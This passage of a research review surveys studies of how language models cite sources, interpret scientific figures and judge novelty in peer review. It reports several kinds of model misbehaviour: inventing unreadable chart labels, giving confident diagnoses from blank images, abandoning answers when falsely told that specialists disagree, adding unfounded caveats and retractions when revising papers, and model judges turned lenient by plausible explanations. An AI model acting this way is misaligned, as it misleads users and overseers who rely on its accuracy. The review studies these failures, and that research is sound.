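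When the prompt asked for recent work, restricting references to a range of years ending in 2025 and typically about five years long, the confirmed share fell sharply, to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models almost always gave a year inside the range, so the lists appeared to follow the instruction. Seifi and Seyfi also asked for references from 2020 or later, which may have raised the rates they reported.

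Models that search rarely give citations that lead to no record. Jeong gave three models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) ten biomedical search tools, including PubMed and a registry of clinical trials, and checked the 4,863 citations they produced. About 35, or 0.7%, led to no record. But the rate for GLM-5.1 was 15.3%, mostly because of trial registration numbers that it supplied from training instead of looking up.

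### Real papers that do not support the claim

A working link can still lead to the wrong source. One of Jeong's models named the right trial and gave a roughly correct result, that a Covid-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic infection. But the PubMed number it gave belongs to an ophthalmology study with no mention of a vaccine.

To find out how common such cases are, Jeong had GLM-5.1 compare claims with the titles and abstracts of the papers cited for them, using 4,649 real citations from answers to unresolved biomedical research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7% and did not support it in 15.9%. (Jeong's text once gives 28.1% for partial support, but the results for the individual models add up to 46.7%.) Jeong calls the last group "wrong-paper" citations, though it also includes papers on the right subject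 that don't support the claim.

| Model | Real citations | Supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it | Does not support it, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall figures mostly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the citations. Giving each model equal weight would raise the unsupported share to 30.0%, but that average depends heavily on GLM-5.1's 97 citations.

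The second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was more lenient overall and put the unsupported share at 10.6%. Both judges ranked the three models in the same order. Jeong also had a judge read 149 papers in full instead of only the abstracts, and the unsupported share was 16.1%, almost the same as before. People without specialist training checked a small sample. They flagged fewer citations than the judges did and agreed with them only weakly to moderately. No medical experts have checked the grades yet. A fair estimate of the unsupported share for these models is therefore 10% to 16%. The share in the middle category, which holds nearly half the citations, is more uncertain.

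Jeong's test also gives a reason to distrust answer keys written by models. A model had drafted a reference answer for each question, and nearly all the papers it cited were real. But according to two model judges, about 74% of some 360 citations did not support the claims they accompanied. Jeong used the drafts only as background when writing the grading criteria. Treating their citations as correct would have rewarded models for repeating the errors.

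### Which claims the percentage counts

Jeong's rates are shares of citations, so they leave out claims that have no citation, and some models rarely cite. Jeong reports a citation rate of 38.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.9% for GLM-5.1 on 1,969 of the questions, which suggests that most of their answers had no reference to audit.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting two rates. In September 2026 they tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions, which GPT-4o mini had written from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. For each question, they gave every model the same guideline sections and told it to follow each clinical claim with a short, word-for-word quote from one of them, so that a reader could check the claim without opening another document.

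The researchers counted the claims that had a quote, then used software to check that the quote appeared in the guideline. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided whether the quotes alone supported the claim. *Strict support* means that the quotes covered every point in the claim. The first rate is the number of strictly supported claims divided by the number of claims with a genuine quote. The second rate divides by all claims instead.

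| Model | All claims | Claims with a genuine quote | Strictly supported | Share of quoted claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 207 | 75 | 36.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 195 | 86 | 44.1% | 24.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 647 | 219 | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 645 | 244 | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 612 | 450 | 73.5% | 73.5% |
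| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 527 | 405 | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 563 | 445 | 79.0% | 78.3% |

GPT-4.1 mini does slightly better than Kimi K3 on the first rate, but Kimi K3 does two and a half times as well on the second. GPT-4.1 mini gave a genuine quote for only 207 of its 570 claims, and the first rate leaves out the other 363. The two rates are nearly equal for models that give a genuine quote for almost every claim.

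Even a rate over all claims depends on what the auditor counts as a claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 792 sentences, but only 345 passed the filter for factual claims. The model often built quoted text into its own sentences, so when the software removed the citations, too little remained to count as a claim.

Across all 14 models, the share of quoted claims with strict support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. Of 7,049 quoted claims, the judge found only 118 with no support and two that the quote contradicted. Nearly all the other claims that lacked strict support were partially supported, so the low figures do not mean that the models cited irrelevant passages.

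Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types. The most common was the *unsupported addition*, in which the quote covers only part of the sentence, as with the starting week for aspirin. Adding up their counts for all the models gives 2,725 such cases out of 3,145, or 87%. Another 293 were *strength inflation*, such as turning "should" into "must", and 115 were *scope inflation*, such as extending advice for diabetic patients to everyone. Only 12 were *causal upgrades*, which present an association as a cause. Causal upgrades would probably be more common with research papers, because guidelines mostly consist of recommendations and contain few bare associations.

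Many of the additions had a basis in the guideline. When the judge searched the sections the model had read for better quotes, Claude Opus 5's supported share rose from 37.1% to 85.1% of all claims, but GPT-4.1 mini's reached only 29.3%. The main weakness, at least for the larger models, was therefore in choosing quotes. A clinician who sees only the quote still has to look up the starting week, even if the guideline supports it.

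These grades are more trustworthy than Jeong's. Two of the researchers each graded 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each researcher's agreement with the judge was between 0.81 and 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The conditions were easier than in ordinary use because the guidelines were known to contain an answer to every question. A prompt that told the models to quote support for every point raised most of the scores but did not close the gap.

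### A literature of 102 articles

Checking citations one at a time cannot show whether a model has represented a whole literature fairly. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested this with the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They knew the full extent of this literature because one of them had led an earlier review, which identified 102 articles that use the term. The plume is central to 18 of these articles or to their arguments, and the other 84 mention it only in passing.

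In July and August 2026, five AI tools searched for these articles. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found the most, with 42, while Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, found 15. Together the five tools found 57, not counting 19 more that Gemini Deep Research reported without naming. Much of the gap was due to access, since Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79 after a researcher logged in to a university library.

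A model that has searched without a library login therefore has weak grounds for saying that no earlier study exists. The five tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so a summary of "previous studies" based on such a search overrepresents recent ones.

The researchers then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM, and asked each tool to classify them. All three tools identified the 18 substantial articles, but Codex also classed 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. As a result, only 21% of the articles that Codex classed as substantial were substantial, compared with 35% for Claude Code.

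The tools were much better at copying text. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the article cited, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. But an accurate quotation can come from a passing mention in an article that offers no direct evidence on the point, and checking the wording would not reveal this.

Finally, each tool wrote a synthesis of the literature. The prompt forbade describing anything as consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. All three tools still described the areas of agreement with more confidence than the articles justified, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which text, rated the syntheses higher for accuracy than for insight. One of the experts was the earlier review's lead author, and the test covered a single topic in meteorology, which may not be typical.

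The experts also found an error that a citation audit would miss. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles describe it that way too, but the original definition is a layer of warm, dry air above a moist one.

### Overstated and understated claims

A model can also cite the right source but change the strength of its claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. The first is dropping the quantity or the group studied, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general. The second is changing the past tense to the present, so that "the patients had smaller hippocampi" becomes "patients with depression have smaller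 hippocampi". The third is turning a result into a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts contained one in 65 cases with a simple prompt and in 80 cases with a prompt to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries from six of the ten models had significantly higher odds of containing a broad conclusion than the original abstracts. The difference was not significant for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

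Expert authors who summarised 100 clinical articles for a medical journal's digest did not significantly broaden the articles' conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in model summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries. The models were versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

Peters and Chin-Yee used a broad measure of overgeneralisation. It counts a change of tense even when other evidence justifies the general statement, and they did not check whether it did. They used the original text as the standard, which is reasonable for judging a summary and also for judging whether a source supports a claim. They collected the last summaries in March 2025, and there appears to be no published replication with newer models.

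More recent work on a different task found a change in the opposite direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked them to revise each one so that it would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, writing that the claim did not hold or that nobody had shown it. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 12% and 0.4%. No model other than GPT-6 Astra retracted more than 1.0%.

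GPT-6 Astra also added caveats that had no basis in the paragraph it was revising. In paragraphs comparing a paper with earlier work, where authors make many of their statements about the literature, it wrote 0.81 such caveats per 100 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals. In the analysis of results, it wrote 1.30 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals.

Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. The prompt for these revisions had asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. None of the 18 affected a claim that both students considered supported. The added caveats were less useful. The students examined 60 of them, from three models, and both judged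 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

The number of unfounded caveats depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added any. When they asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning review, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. In the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied, however, requests for accuracy were associated with broader conclusions. The two studies' models and tasks differ too much to show that models have moved from overstatement to understatement over time. Users can reasonably conclude that asking for accuracy does not guarantee a claim of the right strength.

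A model's support rate in an audit also depends on how strong its claims are, because a vague sentence is easier to support than a precise one. A model could raise its rate by writing sentences like "some earlier work may be consistent with this". Zhang and colleagues compared sentences of similar length and found that the two Claude models they examined scored below GPT-5.4 at every length, but length is only a rough guide to how much a sentence claims.

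### Appeals to the literature without a citation

Citation audits are least informative when a model writes "studies have shown" and names no study. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* describes a small test in which four models answered background questions from systematic reviews. Only Perplexity, which is built around web search, gave scientific citations. The other three gave none even when asked, and some replied that they could not. Their answers still seemed clinically plausible, and evaluating and fact-checking them took between 10 minutes and an hour per review. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on patient information, also notes that models often leave out references unless the user asks for them.

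Newer models cite sources when they have documents and clear instructions. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of the 14 models attached a citation to at least 92% of their claims, and the other three did so for between 50% and 75%. Those figures cover all clinical claims, most of which are not about what the literature shows, and the prompt required a citation every time.

No one appears to have published a count of how often language models' ordinary answers claim support from the literature without citing a source, or of how many of those claims are correct. Such a count would need a sample of real conversations, a rule for recognising phrases such as "consistent with previous studies", and a search for evidence on each claim. The search would take the most work, because each claim would have to be checked against the literature as a whole.

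## Tests in which models interpret scientific figures and images

To say whether the literature supports a finding shown in an image, a model has to read the image (the bar for patients is lower than the bar for controls), interpret the reading (the patients have smaller hippocampi) and relate the interpretation to earlier work (other researchers found the same). If the model misreads the image, the error carries through the later steps, and the literature may well support a finding that the image does not show.

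A vision-language model can also describe a chart from prior knowledge without reading it. For example, textbooks associate depression with a smaller hippocampus, so a model can write "reduced hippocampal volume, consistent with previous studies" under any chart of depressed patients. The sentence will often be right, and the reader will notice a problem only if the chart shows something else.

In *Illusion of competence*, Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify images of blood cells and asked it to explain each classification. When GPT-4o named the wrong cell type, it often described the textbook features of that type instead of the features in the image. An expert who did not know which classifications were right rated 30% of the explanations for misclassified cells as poor or misleading, so the other 70% scored "fair" or better even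 though they argued for the wrong cell type. The sample was small, with five misclassified images per type.

### Two mismatches in early tests of GPT-4V

OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT in September 2023 with the GPT-4V model. In *Scientific figures interpreted by ChatGPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT four multi-panel figures from cancer research, repeated each session three times and marked its statements as true or false. For every figure, more than 85% of the statements that drew on background knowledge were true, but fewer than 60% of those about colour were.

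Sometimes GPT-4V combined a wrong observation with valid background knowledge. One figure showed gene activity around the gene YY1 and used the label "I" for inactive promoters (stretches of DNA that can start a gene's activity but are not doing so). In one session, GPT-4V took "I" to mean introns, which are parts of a gene that cells cut out of its RNA copy. It then gave a correct explanation of how DNA inside introns can regulate genes, which had nothing to do with the figure. For this figure, about 5% to 15% of the statements that cited valid knowledge used it to justify a wrong observation. Wang and colleagues consider these errors more dangerous than misreporting a colour, which anyone can spot by looking at the figure.

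In *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*, a review of the chatbot's first year, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also describe the reverse, *a right observation with invalid or irrelevant background knowledge*. They do not say how common it is.

An audit of cited sources would catch only one of these mismatches. If GPT-4V had cited a real paper on regulation by introns, the paper would have supported the general statement, and an auditor who didn't look at the figure would have found nothing wrong. Irrelevant knowledge is easier to catch because the cited paper would not be about the finding.

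Misreading images was also the main problem on questions from the US medical licensing exam. In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, health professionals attributed 42 of GPT-4V's 55 wrong responses to misunderstanding the image. GPT-4V interpreted the image in more than 80% of its responses, whether or not the answer was right, so an interpretation was little evidence that the answer was correct. In one case, GPT-4V changed its answer when the researchers removed an X-ray, which is better evidence than an interpretation that it had used the image.

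These error rates are now history, since newer models read figures much better. The mismatches themselves have not disappeared.

### Labels that nobody can read

Models that read clear figures equally well can behave very differently when part of a figure is unreadable. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the intact charts almost equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100.

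The researchers then blurred 228 labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart and asked the models about them directly. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases and admitted uncertainty in 8%, so some answers must have done both. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71%, and no other model did so in more than 19%. When the blurred label in one chart was "Academic Funding", GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the chart.

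GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable part of the chart in 23% of cases when Oamen and colleagues asked it only to describe the chart, and in 8% when they asked it a direct question. They suspect that training models to be helpful makes them more likely to give a definite answer, but they did not test this.

Guessing a label is reasonable when it can be inferred from the rest of the chart, as with a missing number on a regular axis. For such labels, 59% of GPT-5.2's guesses and 66% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were correct. For labels that nobody could infer, only 5% to 14% of the models' guesses were correct. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the label could be inferred.

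Oamen and colleagues also put two or three false claims into each of 100 captions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image on 89% of these claims. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, did so on only 5% and almost always repeated the caption instead. Other questions mentioned something that was not in the chart, such as a benchmark line. On a scale from 0 (accepts the false premise) to 1 (rejects it), GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 on these questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88.

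### Claims checked against their own figure

Judging whether a figure supports a sentence takes more than reading the figure's labels. For *MUSCICLAIMS*, Lal, Bandham and colleagues (2025) took 505 sentences from the results sections of biology, chemistry and physics papers, each referring to one figure. They assumed that the figure supported the sentence as published. They then wrote a version of each sentence that the figure contradicts, for example by changing "suppresses" to "enhances", and paired each original sentence with an unrelated figure from the same paper, for which the right verdict is "neutral".

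The researchers tested 12 models, the newest from April 2025. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did best, with an average F1 of 0.72 across the three verdicts. Most of the others accepted claims too often. GPT-4o recognised 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones. Its "support" verdicts were right 43% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing. The edited sentences closely resemble true ones, so this bias is consistent with models giving too much weight to resemblance, although Lal and colleagues did not test that.

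One test used the biology claims to measure how much the models relied on the figure itself. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.52 with the figure and its caption and 0.50 with the caption alone, so the figure added almost nothing. The figure helped more when GPT-4o reasoned before answering (0.56 with both, 0.44 with the caption alone). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.68 with both and 0.58 with the caption alone.

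Some of the sentences contain both an observation visible in the figure and an inference that requires specialist knowledge. GPT-4o changed its verdict for 30% of the sentence pairs where the researchers had altered the inference, but only 13% of those where they had altered the observation. This is consistent with GPT-4o checking the sentences against its background knowledge more than against the figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed hardly any difference (50% and 47%), so the pattern does not hold for all models.

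The models also had difficulty finding the right part of the figure. In a sample of 101 claims, the four models that the researchers examined more closely did better when shown only the relevant panel than when shown the whole figure.

### Right answers with wrong evidence

A model may also answer correctly but misreport the experiment. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in multi-panel figures, where a reader might identify a material in one panel and look up its measurements in another. For each question, the models chose one of four options and gave a short explanation.

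For 251 of the questions, the researchers checked four things in each of 15 models' responses: whether the model picked the right object, applied the right experimental conditions, followed its chosen object to the matching evidence in another panel, and read that evidence correctly. GPT-6 Astra graded the responses using reference records that people had reviewed.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with all four facts right | Share of right answers with a factual error |
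|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.7% | 66.1% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.1% | 57.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.3% | 62.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 37.5% | 24.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.0% | 14.3% | 56.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 190 right answers. Sixteen contained a factual error and another eight lacked complete support, leaving 166 that were correct and fully supported. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5.4 mini but fewer with all the facts right. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the weaker models' high error rates among right answers, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

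Some errors resembled those in which GPT-4V combined a wrong observation with valid knowledge. On a question about a group of mice, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, picked the human group instead and then read that group's plot correctly.

Lu and colleagues also tried to correct such errors on 57 questions. When they told Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and conditions to look for, without giving it the measurement, its correct readings rose from 29 to 42. Giving it enlarged sections of the figure raised the number only to 30. This model's main difficulty was therefore finding the right place in the figure. Two smaller models did best with both kinds of help.

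Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 67.3% of 247 questions correctly with the image and still answered 34.5% correctly without it. The image raised InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy only from 33.5% to 38.6%, a difference that may be due to chance. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports a similar problem with whole documents, in which models in a test called CiteVQA answered questions about PDFs correctly but pointed to the wrong place in the file.

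### Diagnoses from a blank image

Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tested whether a model defends an answer less firmly when the answer is not based on the image. If it does, users might be able to expose such answers by challenging them. The researchers used 60 questions from the Italian state exam for physicians, each with a medical image that they either left in place or replaced with a white rectangle of the same size. They describe the model only as a frontier vision-language model.

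The written case descriptions often revealed the answer. In earlier tests, the model had answered 38 of the questions correctly every time, with or without the image, and only four consistently required the image. When the model received a blank image, it began by reporting this on 35 of the 60 questions, but it still gave a confident answer to 29 of those 35, even though the instructions explicitly allowed it to decline.

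The researchers then challenged the answers in two ways. In one, they falsely told the model that three specialists agreed on a different diagnosis. In the other, they only asked whether the model was sure and told it to reconsider.

| Challenge | Changed its answer, real image | Changed its answer, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |

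Diagnoses from a blank image were not clearly easier to overturn than diagnoses from a real one. After the simple question, they were if anything more stable, although that difference is borderline. After the claim about specialists, the model changed nearly every answer, which left little room for a difference. A second model, from another company, changed its answers much less often, and did so at similar rates with the image (34.2%) and without it (36.8%).

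In one test, a model was given a blank image in place of an electrocardiogram. It first said that it could see no tracing. When asked whether it was sure, it reported an irregular heart rhythm. Two turns later, it said that the image was empty and that it had tried to see something that was perhaps not there, and then it gave a different diagnosis. It changed its answer every time over ten rounds of the same question.

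The study is small and covers one exam in one language. Still, when a user challenges a diagnosis, how firmly the model defends it is weak evidence of whether the model based it on the image.

### Plausible explanations mislead model judges

Researchers often use a vision-language model to judge another model's answers about images, and those answers usually come with an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the explanation affects the verdict by changing only the explanation and keeping the image, question and answer the same.

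The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Each of 14 model judges received the image but no reference answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the two lower ratings as a rejection.

| Explanation shown to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
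|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, step-by-step reasoning by 13.8 and persuasive arguments by 12.5, so persuasive techniques added nothing on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the change.

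Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more lenient. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R the share of right answers it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The judge's ability to discriminate is d′ = z(W) − z(R), and its strictness is c = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

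The averages in the table give a d′ of about 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain justification, while c falls from about −0.46 to −0.84. Across individual judges, c fell by an average of 0.39, and the small change in d′ was within the margin of error. With a justification, the judges were more lenient but not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The effect of an explanation depended on its content. An explanation with no content made the judges slightly stricter, and one taken from a different question made them much stricter. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, and 10% once an empty one was added.

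The effect of explanations varied by model and subject. The eight open models lost about 20 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna was misled on a separate set of pictures. Plain justifications lowered scores by 8.2 points on charts, 9.4 on medical images and 20.9 on the hallucination questions.

Telling the judges to be conservative was the most effective remedy the researchers tried, but it did not work for every model. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 1.0. It is probably safest to have the judge rate the answer before it sees the explanation.

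### References tested apart from the figures

*Accuracy and hallucination of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in scientific figure interpretation and reference retrieval*, a 2025 preprint, tested figure interpretation and reference retrieval separately. The researchers rated the models' interpretations of 15 figures for qualities such as relevance, clarity and depth. They then collected references on seven topics and scored errors in titles, identifiers, journals, authors and dates.

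The hallucination scores were 91.43% for DeepSeek-R1, 39.14% for ChatGPT-4o and 26.57% for Deep Research, OpenAI's search agent. These scores include errors in details as well as invented papers, so 91.43% is not the share of references that were invented. They also don't measure how often a model would cite a real and relevant paper for its own interpretation of a figure.

| Study | Reading the image | Interpreting it | Relating it to other publications |
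|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Background knowledge only |
| Kukuljan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as a cell type | No |
| Oamen and colleagues | Yes | In part | No |
| Lal and colleagues | Yes | Yes, against the same paper | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, within the figure | No |
| Felizzi and colleagues | Yes, by removing the image | Yes, as a diagnosis | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes, as judges of an answer | In part | No |
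| *Accuracy and hallucination of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in scientific figure interpretation* | Yes | Yes | References on separate topics |

None of these studies directly tests how accurately models say that the literature supports a finding shown in a figure or image. The early GPT-4V study came closest. The researchers marked statements of background knowledge as true or false, but they did not check whether publications supported the finding in the figure. NeuroClaimBench compares brain-imaging findings with the literature, but its judges decide from statistics, not scans.

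A direct test could use charts that contradict textbook findings, such as one in which patients with depression have larger hippocampi than controls. Researchers would ask the model what the chart shows and whether earlier studies found the same, and check both answers. If the model wrote that the chart shows reduced volume, in line with previous studies, it would have misread the chart but could still be right about the literature. No one appears to have published such a test.

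## Statements about earlier work when models review papers

A reviewer who calls a paper novel or says "this has been done before" is making a support statement, because both are claims about whether an existing publication reports the same thing. Language models now write both. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that models had a part in 17% to 21% of recent reviews at leading machine-learning conferences.

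### One paper or a recorded search

One paper, which a reader can check, is enough to show that something has been done before, but no single document can show that nobody has reported a finding. The best available support for that claim is a record of the search, listing the databases, queries, dates and results that somebody read. Even then, the conclusion applies only to what the search covered, as in the condition that Min and colleagues set for answering "no". The AI tools that searched for articles on the Spanish plume missed many of them, so an empty result from one of those searches would have been weak evidence that no articles existed.

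A claim of novelty is easy to write because it needs no reference. Checking it is harder, since a reader who doubts it has to search for earlier work that did the same thing.

Whether a finding is new also depends on how closely an earlier paper must match it. Smaller hippocampi in depression are an old finding, but the same result in left-handed teenagers within six months of a first episode might be new. Most of Wei and colleagues' brain-imaging findings would count as novel by the strict standard they used for direct evidence. Two reviewers who agree on what the literature shows can therefore still disagree about whether a paper is novel.

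### How PRISM scores a novelty claim

One part of PRISM, a benchmark for reviews, tests whether earlier papers support a reviewer's statements about novelty. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, first copies out the sentences in a review that call the paper new or not new, and extracts the paper's task and main contributions. Software turns these into queries for Semantic Scholar, removes near-duplicates and papers from after the submission year, and keeps up to 30 varied results. The judge then scores each novelty claim against the title and abstract of each retrieved paper.

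| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | The retrieved paper supports the reviewer's claim |
| +1 | There is some similarity, but the reviewer's "not novel" is too strong |
| 0 | The claim is too vague to check |
| −1 | The reviewer missed very close earlier work |
| −2 | The retrieved paper contradicts the claim, or offers no support for it |

A claim's score is the average of the scores for the three most relevant papers, weighted by relevance. The final novelty score is (S + 2)/4, where S is the mean score of all claims in the review, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

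Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues work through three example claims from human reviews of a conference paper, which proposed a way to redistribute attention in models that handle images and text.

| Reviewer's claim | Paper on image translation | Paper on industrial anomalies | Paper on audio and video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not novel | −2 | +2 | +2 | 0.67 |
| Novel | −2 | +2 | +2 | 0.67 |
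| Somewhat novel | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2.00 |

The mean is 1.11, which gives a novelty score of 0.778. But the judge gave "novel" and "not novel" identical scores based on the same three papers. It counted the paper on industrial anomalies as support for "novel" because that paper discusses a novel framework of its own, which is no evidence that the reviewed paper is new. It also gave the image-translation paper −2 twice for containing nothing relevant, then +2 for supporting the milder claim.

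A score of −2 covers both contradiction and missing support, so an irrelevant search result counts against a reviewer as much as one that contradicts the claim. If the judge had given the image-translation paper 0 for the first two claims, the novelty score would have been 0.889.

### Model and human reviewers on PRISM

Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues applied PRISM to reviews of 600 submissions to three machine-learning conferences (ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025). They compared the human reviews with reviews from five automated systems. Most of these systems ran on open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the best current models.

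| Reviewer | Novelty score | Accepted papers minus rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| SEA | 0.854 | +0.029 |
| TreeReview | 0.813 | +0.035 |
| Human reviewers | 0.802 | +0.051 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.800 | +0.024 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.789 | +0.021 |
| DeepReview | 0.769 | +0.037 |

SEA scored significantly higher than the human reviewers at all three conferences. Part of its lead may come from how often it called work novel, which it did in 83% of its claims, compared with 62% for humans and 41% for DeepReview. For every reviewer, "novel" claims scored higher than "not novel" ones. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues explain that PRISM tends to credit "novel" when the search finds nothing close, but gives "not novel" full credit only if the search finds a specific earlier paper. The scoring therefore favours "novel" claims, even though they are harder to establish.

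The judge's scores are also open to doubt. Fifteen senior researchers rescored claims from 25 papers, and their agreement with the judge on novelty was only fair (a kappa of 0.332). With a different judge on 150 papers, SEA's score fell from 0.841 to 0.734. SEA still scored highest, but the drop was larger than the gap between SEA and DeepReview in the main results.

The table's last column compares the reviews with the conferences' decisions. Human reviewers' novelty claims scored significantly higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones. The automated systems' claims also scored higher for accepted papers, but none of those differences was significant.

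### Agreement with reviewers at ICLR 2025

In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model reaches the same conclusion about a submission's novelty as the reviewers, and for similar reasons. Their system, built on GPT-4.1, collects the papers a submission cites and adds others from five keyword searches. It selects the 20 most relevant, summarises their methods, results and novelty claims, and compares the submission's contributions with them.

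On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the system's reasoning aligned with the human reviewers' in 86.5% of cases, and its conclusion agreed with theirs in 75.3%. Between pairs of human reviewers, the figures were 65.1% and 62.8%. Human reviewers often concentrate on different aspects of a paper, such as the method or the application, so an assessment that covers every aspect can partly match each of them. Afzal and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the system's higher figures.

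The test also favoured the system in other ways. GPT-4.1 rewrote the reviewers' scattered comments into the reference assessments and then judged the system's answers against them. The researchers had also designed the prompts after studying reviews of the same 182 submissions, and the prompts made the largest difference to the scores. A simple prompt reached 39.3% on reasoning and 24.7% on conclusions, while the researchers' own prompt reached 80.0% and 71.5% before they added the other components. Three doctoral students judged the system less favourably, preferring its assessment to a human reviewer's in 36% of comparisons and calling 41% ties.

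When the system disagreed with the reviewers, it was usually too favourable. It gave a positive assessment where the reviewers' was neutral or negative in 16.3% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.0%. When human reviewers were compared with each other, the figures were 6.7% and 15.0%.

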